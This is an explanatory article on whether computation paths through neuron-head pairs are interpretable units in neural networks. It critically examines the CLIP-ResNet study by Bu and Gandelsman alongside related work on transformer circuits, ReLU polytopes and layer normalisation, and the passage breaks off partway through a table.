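# Are individual computation paths interpretable units across neural networks?

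## What a computation path is and what is claimed for it

A computation path is one route a signal can take through a neural network to its output, named by the parts it passes through. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have mostly described networks by larger pieces such as single neurons, attention heads or whole layers. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) argued that people can understand paths too, based on one family of image models. Whether this applies to neural networks in general is an open question.

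### Neurons, heads and a shared space for images and words

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and a neuron is one number in such a list. To compute it, the layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. "Neuron" here means the value after that function. In an image model, a neuron has a separate value at each location in the image, so it can be high in one corner and zero everywhere else.

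Attention heads move information between positions, which are patches in an image or words in a text. A head gives every position a weight that depends on the input, takes the weighted sum of what the network has stored at those positions, and multiplies the result by a matrix that is the same for every input. A layer usually has several heads, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that one can treat them as independent parts whose outputs add. The paper studied transformers, the design behind today's language models.

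Many networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that a signal can skip the layer. In a transformer, these additions form a running total from the first layer to the last. Apart from a rescaling step, each layer's output stays in that total as a separate term. ResNets, an older design for images, apply a ReLU after each addition, which mixes the terms and limits how far back from the output anyone can split the network into a plain sum.

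OpenAI's CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Training on captioned pictures from the web teaches them to give an image and its caption vectors that point in similar directions in one shared space. To classify a photograph, one compares its vector with the vectors for "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a car" and so on, and picks the closest. The shared space also helps with interpretability, because if the image vector is a sum of pieces, one can check which words each piece points towards. CLIP's image network comes in a transformer version, CLIP-ViT, and a ResNet version, CLIP-ResNet. The ResNet version ends in a single layer of attention heads (the "attention pooling" layer) that combines all the image locations into one vector.

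### Paths, edges and circuits

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use a network so small that one can list all its paths by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, an intermediate node c and an output d. Each input connects to d directly and also by way of c. That makes four paths:

- a → d
- a → c → d
- b → c → d
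- b → d

An edge is a single step, such as c → d, and two of the four paths share that edge. A circuit is a connected part of the network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of features and the weighted edges between them. The nodes a, c and d with their three edges make a circuit that contains two paths.

An example with made-up weights shows why the distinction matters. Suppose every edge only multiplies its input by a fixed number: 2 for a → d, 1 for a → c, 3 for b → c, 1 for b → d and −2 for c → d. A path's contribution to the output is then the path's input times the weights along the path.

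| Path | Weights along the path | Contribution when a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a → d | 2 | 2 |
| a → c → d | 1 × −2 | −2 |
| b → c → d | 3 × −2 | −6 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 |

The four contributions sum to −5, the network's output. Input a adds 2 through one path and subtracts 2 through the other, so measuring a as a whole shows no effect. Liu and colleagues point to the same cancellation in their nonlinear version, where at some inputs a is active but its two effects on d cancel. Someone analyzing whole neurons would conclude that a is unimportant at those inputs. Nonlinear networks need a more careful definition of a contribution than multiplying weights.

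In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) describe sets of paths as "strictly more expressive" than sets of nodes. Their example is a network with two layers and residual connections. It has four paths, since a signal can go through both layers, only the first, only the second, or neither. Suppose a researcher suspects that both layers matter but that the second does not use the first layer's output. In terms of paths, this means that the path through both layers is unimportant and the other three are important. A list of important layers cannot express this hypothesis, because it would include both layers whether or not the second uses the first's output.

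The drawback is the number of paths, which doubles with each additional residual layer in that example. The number grows much faster if one counts neuron by neuron. Liu and colleagues put a plain network of 12 layers with 128 neurons each, reading a 784-pixel image, at about 10^28 paths. Every study of paths therefore examines only some of them, and its rule for choosing them is part of its evidence.

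Studies also differ in what they count as a path, because one can describe the same computation at several levels of detail. For Liu and colleagues, a path runs from the input to the output and includes one neuron in every layer. For Bu and Gandelsman, a path begins at a neuron in the last convolutional layer, goes through one attention head and ends at the output, without breaking down the computation before that neuron. Both are computation paths in the ordinary sense, but what holds for a path through two components may not hold for one through twelve.

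### Why anyone wants a smaller unit than the neuron

Neurons are convenient to study because they are already there in the network, easy to list, and each a single number, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether some shared visual property could explain this, and found that the neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which can't be distinguished from the weight alone.

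Polysemantic neurons also appear in other models. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found CLIP-ViT neurons that combine concepts as different as ships and cars. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B whose activating text segments fall into several well-separated groups, so any single description leaves out most of them. A survey of work on language models, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), treats polysemanticity as a fundamental challenge to using the neuron as a unit. One proposed cause is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

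Attention heads are the obvious alternative, and some have recognisable roles. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, matched many of CLIP's heads to properties such as location or shape. But shape is a broad property, and there are few heads. The CLIP-ResNet that Bu and Gandelsman studied most closely has 48 in its final layer for everything the model can recognise. A head's output is also a vector, which is harder to summarise than one number. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units researchers use to explain networks, concludes that heads are almost always polysemantic.

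A path through one neuron and one head might come out cleaner than either. Take a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Heads differ in which image locations they give weight to, so one head may pass on the neuron's signal mainly where there are cats and another mainly where there are cars. Each head also sends the signal to the output through its own matrix, so the two paths can add different things to the image vector. In that case a muddled neuron splits into two tidier units, and no extra tool is needed to find them. (Learned features, the best-known rival, do need one: researchers have to train a second model to extract them.)

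However, the heads may not separate the two concepts this way. If all 48 heads pass on information about both cats and cars, splitting the neuron by head produces 48 units that each still mix the two.

### The claim and where it comes from

Bu and Gandelsman conclude in the abstract of a 2025 paper that "examining individual computation paths in neural networks uncovers interpretable units". They wrote the paper for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks part by part. Their experiments cover two sizes of CLIP-ResNet and only the last step of each, from the neurons of the final convolutional layer through the attention pooling to the output. Earlier layers can't be split into paths in the same way because of the ReLUs further back in the network.

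The abstract's wording is much broader than the setting studied. Read literally, it implies that examining paths in a different network will reliably reveal parts people can understand. The authors are more careful in the discussion, where they call the neuron-head pairs "relatively interpretable", report that many still mix concepts, and leave open which small component will prove most useful. Citations of the abstract can easily omit these qualifications.

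The idea predates Bu and Gandelsman's work. Elhage and colleagues rewrote a one-layer, attention-only transformer as a sum with one term for each end-to-end path. They claimed that each term was tractable to understand and that one could reason about it independently of the others. They made this claim only for toy models and said that understanding full-sized ones was a long way off. Bu and Gandelsman apply the idea to a working image model and add a way to attach words to each path.

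### Four questions to put to the claim

The claim bundles together several things that can be true or false separately:

1. Do the path contributions add up to what the network computes?
2. Can a label, meaning a short description in words, predict a path's behaviour on new inputs?
3. Do paths do better than neurons or heads when the same number of units is allowed?
4. Does the result recur in other networks?

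Calling paths "interpretable" requires answering at least questions 1 and 2, because a description is worthless if it is wrong or describes something that is not part of the computation. Saying they are "reliably" interpretable also requires answering questions 3 and 4, since a few good examples could be luck or a peculiarity of one model.

The easiest condition to state, and to overrate, is that the paths' contributions add up to the network's output. If someone labelled all four paths in the small network above and their contributions summed to −3 instead of the actual output, the labels would describe a different network. But a correct total shows only that nothing is missing, and is no evidence that the pieces make sense. One could cut CLIP's image vector into random pieces that add up to it exactly and mean nothing.

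*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) sets a usable standard for labels. A good label lets a person predict which inputs will activate the unit strongly and which will not, and the label must be tested on data separate from the data that suggested it. The common practice of looking at the images that activate a unit most does not meet this standard. If those images all show cats and dogs, "pet" and "animal" fit them equally well, and choosing between the two labels requires images that do not activate the unit strongly.

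Their standard applies to units whose activity is a single number, so they leave out attention heads. A path's contribution in CLIP is a vector, but one number can describe it if the vector always lies along one fixed direction and only its size and sign change. This is the main reason it matters whether path contributions are one-dimensional. Even then, a label can be right about what the path adds to the output and wrong about when it does so, or the reverse. The words closest to the direction show what the path adds, and the images on which the contribution is large show when.

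Olah and colleagues offered seven separate arguments that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves. They drew artificial curves at many angles to see which neurons responded, and they set weights by hand, based on their own understanding, to check that the result detected curves. By comparison, a row of matching pictures proves little about what a unit detects, though no study can do this much testing for tens of thousands of paths.

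Paths have to be compared with other units in equal numbers because there are so many paths. With 48 heads, every neuron gives rise to 48 paths. If 5% of units of any kind looked clean to a human observer, 1,000 neurons would yield 50 clean units and their 48,000 paths would yield 2,400, even though a path would be no more likely to look clean than a neuron. Equal numbers also matter when comparing accuracy, because an explanation that can use more pieces will usually reproduce the network more closely, whatever the pieces are.

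Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different models, though they labelled the proposal speculative. Bu and Gandelsman's claim requires less. Examining paths must remain useful in other networks, but no particular path has to reappear. Even that is not guaranteed. In CLIP-ResNet, a neuron's contribution through all the heads together spreads over several directions, and splitting it by head reduces each part to about one. In CLIP-ViT, Gandelsman and colleagues found that a neuron's whole contribution through all later heads already lies close to a single direction, so splitting it has much less room to help. Both encoders belong to CLIP and learned from captioned images, but a change of data can matter as well as a change of architecture. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that an account of a network that is accurate on one dataset will not in general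 transfer to another.

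## What summing over paths guarantees and where the guarantee ends

If a network only multiplies by weights and adds, the contributions of its paths always sum to its output. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden values, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

- h1 = a·x1 + b·x2
- h2 = c·x1 + d·x2
- y = p·h1 + q·h2

Substituting the first two lines into the third and multiplying out the brackets gives

y = p·a·x1 + p·b·x2 + q·c·x1 + q·d·x2

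Each term is one path. For example, p·a·x1 is the signal that goes from x1 through h1 to y. With another layer below, x1 and x2 would be sums in brackets, and multiplying out would again give one term per path. The argument uses only the rule for expanding brackets, so it works for any depth, width and weights, including random weights.

Most layers also add fixed numbers called biases. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can treat a bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so biases start paths of their own. *DecompX* (2023), a method for tracing how much each input word contributes to a language model's decision, keeps the biases because its pieces would not add up to the model's scores without them.

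### The path expansion of attention-only transformers

Only part of a transformer's computation is linear. Elhage and colleagues studied small language models without MLP layers, which are the layers that contain the neurons. In such a model, an embedding matrix W_E turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. After the attention layers, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector at each position into scores, called logits, for the possible next tokens.

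For each head, write A for its table of attention weights and W_OV for the fixed matrix that it applies to what it moves. For a model with one layer of heads, multiplying out the layers gives

logits = W_U·W_E·(tokens) + Σ over heads h of A_h applied to W_U·W_OV,h·W_E·(tokens)

The term without a head is the direct path. It moves no information between positions, so it can only encode which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term is the path through one head.

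The attention weights come from a separate calculation. For each pair of positions, the head multiplies the two vectors together through another fixed matrix, W_QK, to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Elhage and colleagues call this calculation the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"), and it determines which positions the head reads from. They call the multiplication by W_OV, which determines what the head writes, the OV circuit (for "output" and "value").

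The split predicts a specific kind of mistake. Suppose a head reads the word "keep" from earlier in a sentence and helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head's output depends on the token it reads, "keep", and not on whether the current word is "in" or "at". The same head must therefore also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such mistakes in their one-layer models. The path terms revealed something about these models that would be hard to see without looking inside them.

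An exact formula can summarise very little. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database, because they know how it works but nobody can hold all its contents in mind.

The algebra guarantees that the expansion gives the correct sum for one input, given the attention weights the model used on that input. A thought experiment in the same paper makes this clear. Suppose we run the model once, record all the attention weights, and then run it again with those weights frozen. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so the bracket argument applies in full.

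With a second layer, the expansion gains terms that pass through one head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention table (the product of the two tables) and its own matrix (the product of the two matrices). For example, two heads that each attend one position back combine into one that attends two positions back. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) compares the expansion to perturbation theory in physics, which starts from a simple solution and adds corrections.

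Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had already proved the general version. For an attention-only network of any depth, the output is a sum over all sequences of heads plus one constant:

output = Σ over paths of P_path · X · W_path + constant

X is the table of input vectors, with one row per position. P_path is the product of the attention tables along the path, which change with the input, and W_path is the product of the fixed matrices. All the biases in the network combine into the constant, because the attention weights at each position sum to 1 and so leave a constant unchanged.

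If a path can also skip layers, a network with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13^12 paths, or about 23 trillion. Only 9,649 of them go through two heads or fewer, a manageable list if the longer paths did not matter. Some evidence suggests that longer paths matter less. Dong and colleagues proved that, under a condition on the size of the weights, the differences between positions vanish extremely fast with depth in networks without skip connections or MLP layers. They infer that networks with skip connections rely heavily on short paths. Elhage and colleagues removed the virtual heads from a two-layer model, which had only a small effect on its predictions, though they expected such heads to matter more in larger models.

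A sum over paths can be useful even if no individual path is understood. Dong and colleagues use one to prove a theorem about the whole network, and *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) uses a similar one to study how training combines paths.

### Why a neuron-head pair is one-dimensional

Bu and Gandelsman apply the same expansion to the last step of CLIP-ResNet. Write z(n,i) for the activation of neuron n at image location i, and a(h,i) for the attention weight that head h gives that location. Head h also has a fixed output map, a matrix with one row for each neuron. Write w(n,h) for the row that belongs to neuron n. The contribution of the neuron-head pair is then

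r(n,h) = [Σ over locations i of a(h,i) · z(n,i)] · w(n,h)

The bracket is a single number that changes from image to image, and it multiplies the row w(n,h), a vector that is the same for every image. The pair's contribution is therefore one-dimensional.

Bu and Gandelsman report one-dimensionality as an experimental finding and describe it as approximate. We infer from their published equations that it must hold exactly. The details of the architecture don't change this. CLIP-ResNet adds a learned number to each neuron's value at each location to mark the position, and it adds an extra "location" that holds the average of the others. Both additions change the number in the bracket, but neither changes the row.

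This derivation doesn't depend on training, so the neuron-head pairs of a CLIP-ResNet with random weights would be just as one-dimensional as those of the trained model. One-dimensionality is therefore no evidence that training has given the pairs a meaning. As expected, the model's accuracy stayed the same when Bu and Gandelsman kept only one direction per pair.

A neuron's total contribution is the sum of its pairs' contributions. With H heads, this total combines H fixed vectors in proportions that change with the image, so it can span up to H dimensions. For example, suppose each image has two locations. Head 1 writes in the direction (1, 0) and gives the locations weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Head 2 writes in the direction (0, 1) and gives them weights of 1 and 0. The neuron's activation is 2 at the first location in image A and at the second location in image B.

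| Image | Activations | Pair with head 1 | Pair with head 2 | Neuron's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| B | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

On image A, head 1 contributes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 and head 2 contributes 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2, each in its own direction. On image B, head 1 still contributes 1, but head 2 contributes 0 because it gives zero weight to the location where the neuron is active. The contribution of each neuron-head pair stays on one line across both images, but the total is (1, 2) on image A and (1, 0) on image B, and these point in different directions.

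H is only an upper limit. If head 2 also used weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the total would be (1, 1) on both images, and one direction would be enough. The total needs more than one direction only when the heads write in different directions and their contributions do not rise and fall together. The algebra doesn't determine how often that happens in a trained network.

For this reason, the result for the pairs in CLIP-ResNet had to be one-dimensional, while the result for CLIP-ViT is a fact about the trained model. Gandelsman and colleagues' equations for CLIP-ViT have a fixed vector for each head in every later layer, so a neuron's second-order effect could have spread over many dimensions. They found that it lies close to one direction.

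The derivation also requires the attention layer to apply the same map to a vector wherever the vector comes from. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) studies a variant that rotates each vector by an angle that depends on the distance it travels. Suppose a head gives two positions equal weight, and the rotation turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) for the farther one. A neuron with an activation of 2 then contributes (1, 0) if it is active at the near position and (0, 1) if it is active at the far one, so the path through that neuron and head is no longer one-dimensional.

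García-Castellanos and colleagues trained language models with 124 million and 354 million parameters this way and report better results than with standard attention, especially on long texts. They say that DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 language model, uses the same operation for a different reason. One-dimensional pairs are therefore a property of common attention designs and will not appear in every network with attention heads.

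### Attention weights depend on other paths

The sum over paths treats the attention weights as fixed, but in a running network they depend on the whole input. They must also sum to 1, so more weight on one location leaves less for the others. In image A, for example, a change in some other neuron could shift head 1's weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9). The first neuron's contribution through head 1 would then drop from 1 to 0.2, even though its own activation had not changed.

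Bu and Gandelsman observed an influence of this kind in CLIP-ResNet. The attention pooling puts a very large weight on the last image location, whatever the image shows. They set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much this weight changed. Fewer than 18 neurons had a marked effect. When one of them changes, so does the weight on the last location, along with the weights that many unrelated neuron-head pairs use. The neuron's own path contributions leave out this effect, since they count only what the neuron sends to the output.

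In language models, this kind of influence can be the main thing a head does. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which help a model repeat earlier text. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears early in a passage and "Harry" appears again later. At the second "Harry", the induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises the score of "Potter". It finds the right place because a head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each position. The position of "Potter" then carries the information that "Harry" came before, and the induction head's QK circuit matches this with the current "Harry".

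In the path expansion of the logits, the important path runs from "Potter" through the induction head to the output. The earlier head isn't on that path, but without it the induction head would not attend to "Potter". Someone who ranked heads by their path contributions to the logits could therefore conclude that the earlier head hardly matters. Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who overlooks this connection between the heads would "totally misunderstand" what the earlier head does. Their test of removing the virtual heads could not have detected this connection, because they froze the attention weights before removing anything.

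The attention scores also have a path expansion. Each term multiplies two paths, one from the attending position and one from the position it attends to. This makes the earlier head's contribution visible, but the unit is more complicated than a single path. Softmax then makes every attention weight depend on all the scores together, and the sum over paths does not extend through that step. Formal theory has tended to have the same limit. *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (O'Neill, 2025) describes attention circuits using category theory but covers only linear maps, leaving softmax and layer normalisation for later work.

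### ReLU gates and the polytope view

ReLUs create a more direct dependence between paths. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where each input is 0 or 1:

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when x2 is 1, but has no effect when x2 is 0. The path from x1 is therefore open only when x2 is 1, so the weight on that path is not enough to determine whether it is open.

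It also becomes unclear how much each path contributes. When both inputs are 1, following the weights gives 1 for x1, 1 for x2 and −1 for the bias, which sum to the output of 1. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so by this measure each input has an effect of 1, and the effects sum to 2. Sharing the output equally gives each input one half. All three answers are correct for this neuron, but they use different definitions of "contribution". Methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes, are one way to choose a definition.

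Elhage and colleagues ran into this problem with the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many transformers use. They could not expand through it as they had through attention, and MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. The expansion still works on either side of the nonlinear step. In a one-layer transformer, the sum that enters each neuron splits exactly into paths from the tokens, if we hold the attention weights fixed and ignore normalisation. From the last MLP layer onward, each neuron's effect on the logits is linear. Researchers still have to understand what the neuron does in between. Bu and Gandelsman's pairs start just after a ReLU, so their sum is exact but doesn't explain what makes a neuron active.

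*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes when a ReLU network behaves like a linear one. Each neuron in the first layer divides the space of possible inputs in two. On one side of the boundary the neuron is on and passes its sum along, and on the other it is off and outputs zero. For the neuron above, the boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 1. More neurons add more boundaries, which together cut the space into many flat-sided regions called polytopes.

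Inside one polytope, every neuron is either always on or always off. A path is open if all the neurons on it are on, so the same paths are open for every input in the polytope. Deleting the neurons that are off and removing the ReLUs from the rest leaves a linear network plus biases. For these inputs, the output is exactly the sum over the open paths. Black and colleagues give each polytope a code with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off, and note that the codes can also serve as "labels for pathways" through the network.

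A separate path analysis for each region would be hopeless because there are too many regions. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 on-off patterns, and each additional neuron doubles the limit. Not all the patterns occur, but Black and colleagues say the number of regions still grows exponentially. They plotted a two-dimensional slice through the inputs to a late layer of InceptionV1, using activations from pictures of a banana, a coffee cup and a projector, and even this slice crossed many regions.

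Black and colleagues expect neighbouring regions to compute similar functions. If they do, a description of a path could remain roughly right outside its original region, but the algebra doesn't guarantee this, so how far the description holds is an empirical question. Making a signal stronger can be enough to cross a boundary between regions. With inputs of 0.4 and 0.4, the example neuron outputs 0. Doubling both inputs gives ReLU(0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.6, which opens a path that was closed. In a linear network without biases, doubling the input would only double the output. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations inside an image classifier for a picture of a cougar, the classification changed to cheetah.

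Their account is exact for networks built from ReLUs and similar functions. For smooth functions such as GeLU, it is approximate because the regions have soft edges. It also does not handle attention by itself, because softmax changes the attention weights gradually rather than switching them on and off.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers regularly rescale their vectors to keep the numbers in a convenient range. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts the result by learned amounts. Elhage and colleagues show that only the division causes difficulty, because the other steps amount to a fixed linear map plus a constant. The division scales the whole vector by a single number, but that number depends on every path that contributed to the vector.

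To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a network adds up its path contributions and divides the total by its length. One path contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 4), so the total is (3, 4), which has length 5. After the division, the contributions are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). If the second path is removed, the length falls to 3 and the first path's contribution rises to (1, 0), even though nothing along that path has changed.

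As with attention, the sum is correct for each input once the scaling is known. Dong and colleagues fold the scaling into the weights, which keeps the formula for the path sum but makes those weights depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues describe the scaling as a variable reweighting of all the paths through a given normalisation. Paths through different normalisations are harder to compare because each normalisation has its own scale. Batch normalisation, a related method, avoids the problem by using averages that stay fixed after training.

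With layer normalisation, a path through one neuron and one head still writes along a fixed direction, apart from constants, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. But layer normalisation does change the size of each path's contribution, by an amount that depends on the other paths. Gandelsman and colleagues leave it out of their main derivation for CLIP-ViT and deal with it in an appendix.

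### Rotating the hidden coordinates

Even in a linear network, the paths depend on how we write the hidden layer. Suppose a network copies its two inputs into two hidden values and adds them, so that h1 = x1, h2 = x2 and y = h1 + h2. With x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the paths through h1 contribute 3 to y and the paths through h2 contribute 1.

Now rotate the hidden coordinates by 45 degrees and adjust the output weights to match:

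- g1 = (x1 + x2)/√2
- g2 = (x2 − x1)/√2
- y = √2·g1 + 0·g2

The output is still x1 + x2 for every input, which is 4 here. But the paths through g1 now carry all 4, and the paths through g2 carry nothing. No experiment on the inputs and outputs could show which version is right. Whether a claim such as "the second hidden value carries a quarter of the output" is true therefore depends on how the network is written.

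Setting aside layer normalisation, Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate the running total between a transformer's layers, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing what the model does. Splitting a transformer into paths through the individual entries of that total would therefore produce arbitrary units. Splitting it by heads avoids this problem because the rotation leaves each head's contribution to the logits unchanged.

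A ReLU removes most of the freedom because it acts on each number separately, so rotating the numbers before the ReLU and rotating them back afterwards generally changes the result. The ReLU therefore makes a layer's neurons definite parts of the network, though it also prevents an exact expansion through the layer. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis and suggest that it encourages features to line up with single neurons. This often fails, since many neurons are polysemantic.

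The neuron-head pairs in CLIP-ResNet are well defined in this respect. Each pair starts at a neuron just after a ReLU, and the heads are separate parts because each has its own attention weights. Any rotation of the internal coordinates between a head's value and output matrices changes both matrices but not their product, so the fixed direction w(n,h) stays the same.

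## The CLIP-ResNet study behind the claim

Bu and Gandelsman ran most of their experiments on RN50x16, one of the larger CLIP-ResNets, and repeated the main measurements on the still larger RN50x64. Because of the ReLUs between blocks, they could analyze only the last step of each network. They list this as a limitation because the earlier blocks could give a more complete picture of what the model computes.

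OpenAI's code, reproduced in the documentation for the machine-learning library Backprop, determines the number of units. The last convolutional layer has 32 times as many neurons as the network's "width", and the pooling has one head for every 64 neurons. Configuration files on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, give a width of 96 for RN50x16 and 128 for RN50x64 (*resnet50x64_clip.openai / open_clip_config.json*).

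| | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the last convolutional layer | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Heads in the attention pooling | 48 | 64 |
| Neuron-head pairs | 147,456 | 262,144 |
| Numbers in the image vector | 768 | 1,024 |

Bu and Gandelsman recorded each pair's contributions on 1,000 test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Memory limited them to so few images, because a single image in RN50x16 produces 147,456 vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 113 million numbers. They then altered the contributions in various ways and measured how often the model still chose the right category on ImageNet's separate validation images. This measure is coarse because an altered image vector counts as a success whenever the right caption is still the closest one.

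### One direction per pair

The first experiment measured how much accuracy remains when each unit's contribution can vary along only one direction. For each pair, Bu and Gandelsman took the 50 images with the largest contributions and computed the direction that best fit those contributions. On every validation image, they replaced the pair's contribution with its average plus some amount along that direction. They did the same for whole neurons, allowing up to four directions each.

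| What the reconstruction keeps | Accuracy, RN50x16 | Accuracy, RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (unmodified model) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% | not reported |

The perfect score for pairs follows from the algebra, whatever the model has learned, but the neuron results could have come out differently. Using one direction per neuron lowers accuracy by 3.8 percentage points in RN50x16 and 2.9 in RN50x64, so the heads must send a neuron's signal in different directions, in proportions that vary from image to image. The loss is small, though, and using four directions per neuron reduces it to 0.7 points in RN50x16. That version describes each image with 12,288 numbers, a twelfth of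 the 147,456 needed for one direction per pair. If the goal is a compact description, a few directions per neuron are therefore a better choice than one per pair, with almost the same accuracy.

Each of the 147,456 pairs is a distinct combination of neuron and head, but the directions they write in are not all independent. In OpenAI's code, each head reduces its input to 64 numbers before writing to the image vector. All 3,072 pairs that share a head therefore write within the same 64 dimensions, so at most 64 of their directions are independent and the rest are combinations of those.

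### A fifth of the pairs is 29,491 units

Bu and Gandelsman also report that the pairs' contributions are sparse, meaning that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the effect. They ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions over the 1,000 images, kept the top-ranked ones, and mean-ablated the rest, replacing each contribution with its average over the dataset. Keeping the top 20% of pairs lowered accuracy by about 5%, compared with about 25% when they kept the top 20% of neurons. When they kept only the top 10% of each, accuracy was nearly 38% higher with pairs than with neurons. RN50x64 showed the same pattern.

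Percentages hide how many units each side has:

| Share kept in RN50x16 | Pairs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14,746 | 307 |
| 20% | 29,491 | 614 |
| 100% | 147,456 | 3,072 |

Twenty percent of the pairs is 9.6 times the total number of neurons. Someone explaining the model by labelling each unit would need 29,491 labels for these pairs but only 3,072 for all the neurons. The pairs would still fall about 5% short of full accuracy, while keeping all the neurons loses none. A comparison at equal numbers could use the top 307 neurons and the top 307 pairs, but the published curve doesn't include it because it moves in steps of 10%, and 307 pairs are only 0.2% of the total.

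A set of units can be sparse by percentage without reducing the number of units needed. Suppose a layer has four neurons and four heads, and each neuron sends its whole signal through a different head. Only four of the 16 neuron-head pairs contribute to the output. Keeping those 25% of the pairs preserves the entire output, while keeping 25% of the neurons preserves only one neuron's share. But preserving the entire output takes four units in either case.

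Each neuron has 48 neuron-head pairs, so the top 307 neurons contain 14,736 pairs, almost exactly as many as the top 10% of pairs. The experiment therefore compares choosing pairs individually with choosing the same number in groups of 48. If the ranking is good, choosing individually should do at least as well, because it could select the same groups. But the algebra doesn't require a gap as large as 38%. The gap implies that, in the trained model, the important pairs belong to many different neurons, and many neurons matter mainly through some of their heads. An analysis of whole neurons would miss this routing, though the pairs may still be hard to understand.

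The ranking is imperfect because a pair that adds the same large amount to every image ranks high, even though replacing it with its average would change nothing. A better ranking might preserve more accuracy with fewer pairs or fewer neurons.

The effect of ablation also depends on where in the network it takes place. Bu and Gandelsman replaced contributions after the model had computed its attention weights, so the weights didn't change. In a further test, they replaced the neurons' activations with averages instead, and accuracy fell more, probably because this also changes the attention weights. The sparse set of pairs is enough to rebuild the image vector once the attention weights are known, but those weights may depend on neurons outside that set.

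### Describing directions with words

Bu and Gandelsman used orthogonal matching pursuit to describe each pair's direction with words chosen from the 30,000 most common English words. This method picks the word whose vector best matches the direction, subtracts what that word explains, and repeats the process on what remains. The result is a weighted sum of words, in which a negative weight means that the direction points partly away from the word.

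The study then replaced every pair's direction with its sum of words and measured accuracy again. With 64 words per pair, accuracy was higher than the neuron baseline. This shows that sums of words can replace the directions without ruining the classification, but a list of 64 weighted words is far from a usable label. The pairs use about 9.4 million word weights in total, compared with about 197,000 for the neurons. The study has no control with random directions. Choosing the best 64 words from 30,000 will approximate many directions fairly well, including meaningless ones, so it is hard to know how much of the fit comes from the pairs and how much from the size of the vocabulary.

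Words and pictures can be compared directly for three of the pairs. Bu and Gandelsman show the validation images on which each unit contributes most, and list three of its words:

| Unit | What the images show | Words and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 624 | butterflies | wings (+1.73), butterfly (+1.69), kite (+1.20) |
| Neuron 624 with head 21 | butterfly clothing | butterfly (+2.64), roses (−1.17), grizzlies (+0.91) |
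| Neuron 2384 | routers | kobe (+1.00), alfa (−0.98), redmond (+0.91) |
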